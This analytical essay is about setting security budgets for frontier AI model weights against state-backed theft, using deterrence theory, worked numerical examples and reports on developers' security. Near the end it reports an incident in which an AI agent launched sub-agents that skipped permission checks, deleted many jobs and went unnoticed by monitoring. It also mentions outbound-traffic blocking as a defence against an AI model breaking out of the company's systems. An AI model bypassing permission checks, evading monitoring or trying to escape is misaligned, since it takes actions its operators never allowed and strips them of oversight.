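No court is going to imprison a foreign intelligence service, so the expected penalty in Becker's theory of crime is close to zero for the state itself. The FBI named North Korea as the culprit within two days of the Binance theft, and this does not seem to have hurt the hackers much. Barnhart told Greig that once the money changes hands, the launderers bear the risk of losing it. They presumably pay less for it as a result, but that is a discount on the prize and no deterrent. Four weeks after the theft, the launderers were still at work, and more than $600 million had passed through a single exchange service, according to BNN Bloomberg's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). (Some of the money may have gone through it more than once.)

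A country that trades heavily with its victims has more to lose from their hostility. Axelrod and Iliev note that Chinese industrial espionage had caused so much hostility by 2013 that President Obama's national security adviser called it "key to the future" of relations between the two countries. The spying had gone on for years by then, so the threat of such a reaction had not prevented it.

Punishment matters more for the people a state needs than for the state itself. If an intelligence service bribes an employee to copy a set of weights, that employee can be arrested and imprisoned, and does not share in the $5 billion. Criminal penalties and good internal monitoring can deter the employee even if nothing deters the government, which then has to find a more expensive way in.

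### What the lack of a confirmed theft shows

By December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. The one or two known losses of leading models, from Meta and Mistral, were leaks that have not been tied to a government. If states value weights so highly and are so hard to deter, the lack of a known case needs explaining.

There are at least four possible explanations. The defences may have held. States may have found cheaper substitutes, such as free models and distillation. They may be saving their best methods until a more valuable model appears. Or they may have stolen weights without anyone finding out or saying so.

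Weight theft can easily go unnoticed because the developer still has the weights after someone copies them. Binance, by contrast, discovered its loss because the money was gone. The experts RAND interviewed said that the public never hears about the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for about 14 months.

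The lack of any public report is weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model if such thefts are unlikely to become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen one. The lack of a report should lower that estimate to 17% if a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public, but only to 44% if it had a 20% chance.

Someone who published stolen weights, or openly sold access to them, would probably attract attention, so the lack of public reports suggests that this kind of theft is rare. It is much weaker evidence against theft by an intelligence service that keeps its copy secret.

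It is also weak evidence about the future. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting for higher stakes. Models have become more useful to states since 2023, and a defence that nobody seriously tested then may not be seriously tested until a developer has something worth a state's best effort.

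### Where the formulas break down

The claim that models based on expected losses cannot handle the theft of AI weights is largely right about the budget they recommend, although parts of their reasoning still hold. Nobody has a good estimate of L, the loss from stolen weights, and an average is a poor guide to a loss that may happen only once and that nobody can reverse. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses for this sort of reason. A large loss does not by itself make the formula unusable, since the expected loss, vL, is as easy to calculate for $100 billion as for $100,000.

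Gordon and Loeb's assumption of a fixed threat also fails against a state, though less obviously. The developer's security affects how many attempts the state makes, which methods and people it assigns, and where it ranks the developer among its targets. If no affordable defence can deter the state, security may have little effect on whether it attacks at all, and in that respect the assumption may suit a state better than a criminal. The threat also changes with G, which rises when the developer trains a better model and falls when a rival gives one away.

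Repeated attempts also undermine the 37% ceiling. Suppose a state will make ten independent attempts at theft whatever the developer does. Suppose also that each attempt has a 50% chance of success, every $10 million of security halves this chance, and a theft costs the developer $100 million.

| Spending | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that any of ten succeeds | Spending plus expected loss |
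|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 99.9% | $99.9 million |
| $10 million | 25% | 94% | $104.4 million |
| $20 million | 12.5% | 74% | $93.7 million |
| $30 million | 6.3% | 48% | $77.6 million |
| $40 million | 3.1% | 27% | $67.2 million |
| $50 million | 1.6% | 15% | $64.6 million |
| $60 million | 0.8% | 8% | $67.5 million |

The best budget is about $50 million, half of the expected loss. A manager who spent only 37% of the expected loss would leave the state with a 33% chance of getting the weights, instead of about 15%. A trial budget of $10 million would leave the developer worse off than spending nothing.

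Against a single attempt, this defence satisfies the condition Lelarge needed for the 37% limit, because each $10 million removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. With ten attempts, however, that percentage rises from about 6% for the first $10 million to about 46% for the fifth, so the condition fails. The early spending achieves little because an attacker with ten attempts is still likely to succeed at least once.

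If the theft would cost $5 billion instead, the best budget on the same assumptions is about $108 million, or 2% of the expected loss, while the 37% ceiling is $1.8 billion. The ceiling is far too high to be useful here, although it was too low in the previous case, and a developer that can't estimate its loss doesn't know which case it is in.

### What still works

Defence can limit the damage even when it does not deter the attacker. In 2012 Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco. Axelrod and Iliev say it did so partly to show that it would not stay passive after Stuxnet. The attack spread to 30,000 workstations but did not reach the systems that run the company's critical infrastructure, because those were on isolated networks.

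A developer can also compare one protection with another without knowing what its weights are worth. Suppose the chance of theft this year is 30%. Measure A costs $5 million and lowers it to 20%, while measure B costs $10 million and lowers it to 15%. A removes two percentage points of risk per million dollars and B removes one and a half. If a theft would cost $1 billion, A saves $20 of expected loss per dollar spent and B saves $15. A loss of $100 billion would multiply both figures by 100, so A would still save more per dollar.

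The comparison is only as accurate as its percentages, which have to cover the state's whole campaign. As the table shows, a measure that halves the chance that one attempt succeeds may barely change the chance that at least one of ten does. Measures that work only in combination, like locks on ten doors when a burglar will try them all, have to be compared as packages.

The order in which to buy security measures can also depend on the attacker. Training staff to spot fake emails may remove the most risk per dollar when the likely thief is a criminal gang, while checking the background of new employees may do more against a state, which can get an agent hired. If theft by a state would do more harm, the developer has to give the state more weight when comparing measures, so it needs at least a rough idea of how much worse the harm would be. It also needs an estimate of the loss to decide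 when to stop buying, because the order alone doesn't show whether a measure is worth its price.

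## Setting a security budget for frontier model weights

A developer that has ranked its possible security measures still has to decide how many to adopt, without a good estimate of the losses a theft would cause. The developer or a regulator could minimise the expected loss to everyone, give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or fix a required level of security and meet it as cheaply as possible.

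### Four budgets for one model

In an invented example, a developer can leave its security as it is or buy one of three packages, whose prices include the cost of slower research. Every theft costs the developer $2 billion, and one theft in ten also costs other people $80 billion because of how the thief uses the model. The average total loss per theft is therefore $10 billion.

| Package | Price | Chance of theft this year | Price plus developer's own expected loss | Price plus everyone's expected loss | Same, counting the worst outcome four times |
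|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0 | 40% | $0.80 billion | $4.00 billion | $13.84 billion |
| Basic | $0.3 billion | 20% | **$0.70 billion** | $2.30 billion | $7.22 billion |
| Strong | $1.0 billion | 10% | $1.20 billion | **$2.00 billion** | $4.46 billion |
| Strictest | $2.5 billion | 5% | $2.60 billion | $3.00 billion | **$4.23 billion** |

A developer that counts only its own losses buys the Basic package.

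### Minimising the expected loss to everyone

Adding outsiders' losses, as Gordon and Loeb did in 2015, makes the Strong package the best choice. To apply this rule, a regulator needs to know the price of each package, how much it lowers the chance of theft, and the average loss to everyone. The loss estimate can be rough, since the Strong package is best whenever the average loss is between $7 billion and $30 billion.

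The main objection is that plausible losses from the theft of a frontier model vary much more than that. If the average loss were $1 billion, the developer should change nothing, but at $100 billion it should buy the Strictest package. Misjudging the attacker matters just as much, because halving every chance in the table has the same effect as halving the loss.

The rule is also risk-neutral, so it treats a certain loss of $10 billion as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 trillion, though few people would.

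### Adding risk aversion

Economists usually explain people's caution about large losses by assuming that a dollar matters more to people who have less. In one common version, halving someone's income makes the next dollar four times as valuable to them. Losing three quarters of their income then hurts them, on average, four times as much per dollar as a small loss would. The last column of the table applies a weight of four to the worst outcome, which makes the Strictest package the best choice. Any weight above about 3.4 would give the same result.

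This rule requires the same inputs as the previous one, plus the range of possible losses, who would bear them and how strongly those people dislike risk. The objection is that the answer depends on a weight nobody can measure. If 340 million Americans shared the $80 billion loss equally, each would lose about $235, and the right weight would be barely above one. If the loss ruined a small number of people, the right weight could be four or more. Deaths are even harder to weigh than financial losses.

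Risk aversion can also make a company spend less on security, although Gordon and Loeb expected a cautious firm to spend more. A firm that buys imperfect protection may lose both the money it spent and the weights. Suppose the developer has $4 billion. If it buys the Strictest package and suffers a theft anyway, it loses $4.5 billion and goes bankrupt. If it had bought nothing, the same theft would have left it with $2 billion. Managers who feared bankruptcy above all would reject the package that best protects the public.

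### Fixing a required level

A regulator could instead cap the chance of theft at 10% and let the developer find the cheapest way to meet that limit. In the example, that is the Strong package. A 5% limit would require the Strictest. The developer needs to know the price and effect of each measure but need not estimate the loss.

Someone still has to choose the level, and that choice implies an estimate of the loss. Cutting the chance of theft from 10% to 5% costs $1.5 billion, which is worthwhile only if the average loss from a theft would be at least $30 billion. A regulator can calculate this figure and judge whether it is plausible. People who cannot agree on an exact loss may still agree on whether it would exceed $30 billion, so this is probably the most practical of the three rules.

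RAND gives another reason to set the security level outside the company. If developers alone decide what counts as secure, one security team's idiosyncratic view could affect far more people than those at the company.

The main objection is that an inspector cannot observe whether a developer's annual chance of theft is 10%. A developer with a 40% chance each year still has an 8% chance of avoiding theft for five years, compared with 59% for a developer at 10%, and this comparison assumes that every theft is detected. In practice, a regulator would have to require specific measures, such as those in RAND's security levels, even though their effectiveness against a state is disputed. A fixed list can also go out of date or prevent a developer from using a cheaper method that works equally well.

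### What stricter security costs

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic. She told the Financial Times that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit employees' access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could also slow research.

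On an isolated network, for example, a researcher who needs new software may have to wait for someone to check it and transfer it to the network. Stricter control of suppliers means inspecting chips and software updates before anyone uses them, so new machines stand idle for longer. Under restricted access, an engineer may need a colleague's approval before using the weights.

Isolation also conflicts with selling the model. RAND notes that customers expect to reach a model online at any time, which limits how far a developer can isolate the computers that run it. Restricting access to the weights may be less disruptive than it seems. According to RAND, most uses of the weights don't require anyone to read them in full, so researchers can often work through an interface that lets them run the model but not copy it.

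Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a rare account of a large security effort. In early April 2026 the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of training models, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had met them by early summer.

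If each engineer cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), three months of their time would cost $37.5 million. Slower research could cost far more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If stricter controls wasted 1% of that, the loss would be about $8 billion.

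Some of these measures protect against more than theft. During the same effort, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. This hinders a thief trying to send out weights as well as an AI model trying to break out of the company's systems, a possibility Anthropic now also treats as a danger. A budget based only on the risk of theft would undervalue such a measure.

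The cost of SL5, the top of RAND's scale, is harder to estimate. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI improved rapidly over the next few years, adequate security would require investment "well beyond" what companies seemed likely to make, and that companies needed to start immediately. An early start matters because secure buildings, vetted suppliers and new hardware take time to produce. SL5 would also require the government's help. Rosen's examples are specialised expertise and classified threat assessments, and a company can't simply buy the latter.

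### A cheap way to trace stolen weights

Some useful measures cost almost nothing. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (January 2026) tested forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that show where a stolen copy came from. Their 128-bit mark records a time and a place, such as a data centre or server. They spread it across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model and added extra bits to correct errors when reading it back.

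Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on a single chip. Brown and colleagues then trained the marked model further on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to change its behaviour. Less than 3% of the mark's bits came out wrong, and the error correction recovered the whole message.

That was a short training run, and Brown and colleagues did not test whether the mark survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. The developer also needs a copy of the stolen weights to read the mark, and may never get one if a state runs the model only on its own machines. Watermarks are therefore more useful against someone who publishes or sells the weights.

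Watermarks could also help deter insiders. With a mark that identifies the server and time of the theft, the developer can shorten the list of suspects and see which route to close. At this price, a watermark is worth adding even if it helps in only a small share of thefts.

### How well developers protect weights now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Rosen told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3, which she considers well below what is needed against a state like China.

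Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but assessors without such access may miss weaknesses as well as protections, so the true level could be lower or higher.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes the appendix on protecting weights in the risk report Anthropic published that month. Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope", meaning that it does not claim its safeguards would stop them. It adds that no other frontier developer meets that standard either.

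The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hourly identity checks on people using privileged accounts. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. This makes the report less useful to attackers, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

Two incidents in the report are more informative than the list:

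- In April contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. That model remained within reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights.
- An employee gave an AI agent a task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company learned of the problem only because the jobs had disappeared.

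In both cases the weakness was in noticing the problem, and a theft of weights would leave nothing missing.

These disclosures may make Anthropic look worse than competitors that say less. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in a separate commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company did not have to reveal much of this information.

Developers are also paying more attention to spies among their staff. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes another Financial Times investigation, which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its employees, and warns in its prospectus that people using false identities have applied for jobs there. Such spending is sensible against a state that might try to get an agent hired.

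### Does spending match the stated risk?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about risk. She thinks they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 90 pages to risks and says that the company's products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The length proves little, because companies selling shares list every risk they can think of to avoid lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks it plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly.

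Spending is harder to judge because Faisal's account of Neuberger's charge includes no security budget for either company. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed the prospectus, so a lack of cash can't explain why it had not done more. The Strictest package in the example would have cost about 2% of that sum.

A security budget would also leave out lost time, which may be a greater burden than any of the spending. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers,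 FT Reports* (2026) links to another report that training will not start before January 2027 and that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost the company about $775 million in sales. That is about 20 times the estimate for the engineers' time, although security accounts for only part of the lost sales. The delay gives the company time to improve its defences before it has a more valuable model to protect.

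### Error, private choice or nothing left to buy

If Neuberger is right that developers spend too little, one of several possible reasons is that they have mistakenly passed up measures that would save them more than they cost. Anthropic's work in the spring gives this some support. Blocking outgoing traffic and reducing the number of accounts with constant access to weights are familiar precautions, and the company might have benefited from extending them sooner. But Anthropic says that its new models had made it a more attractive target and that its staff were using many more AI agents, so it may have responded promptly to a new threat.

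The developer may also be acting rationally in its own interest, like the developer in the example that buys the Basic package when the Strong one would be better for the public. Neuberger's view that the companies could do much more fits this explanation, as does Anthropic's large reserve of cash. Competition may add to the problem, because the first company to slow down could lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that frontier developers should answer to a government agency with power to act on the results of their safety tests. A company that wanted to spend more but feared falling behind would have reason to support such a law. However, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for one, so competition doesn't prevent every costly precaution.

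Another possibility is that nobody can yet buy the missing protection. This best explains why no company is at SL5. It explains less about why companies have not moved beyond SL3, because the measures Rosen recommends already exist. Companies have most likely chosen not to adopt them, since most of the benefit of stopping a state attacker might go to other people. But the evidence for this is circumstantial, and some of the measures may take longer to install than the companies have had.

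Better evidence could separate the three explanations:

| Evidence | If spending is an error | If it is a private choice | If the protection is not yet available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of measures the developer rejected | Some would have saved the developer more than they cost | Some would have been worthwhile only after counting outsiders' losses | None would have given the missing protection |
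| An outside review finds a weakness | The developer fixes it promptly | The developer fixes it only if its own savings exceed the price | The developer agrees but has no way to fix it |
| A law requires every developer to reach SL4 | Protection improves, and developers gain by their own figures | Protection improves, but developers bear a net cost | Spending rises but protection hardly improves |
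| The government provides intelligence and specialists | Developers discover measures they should already have bought | Little changes unless the help makes security cheaper | Protection improves in ways that money alone could not achieve |

Records of rejected measures would be the most useful, because they would show what the managers knew and how they weighed it. They would also help an attacker, so a developer could show them only to assessors it trusted. Anthropic could start by giving RAND the internal access that it says the assessors lacked.
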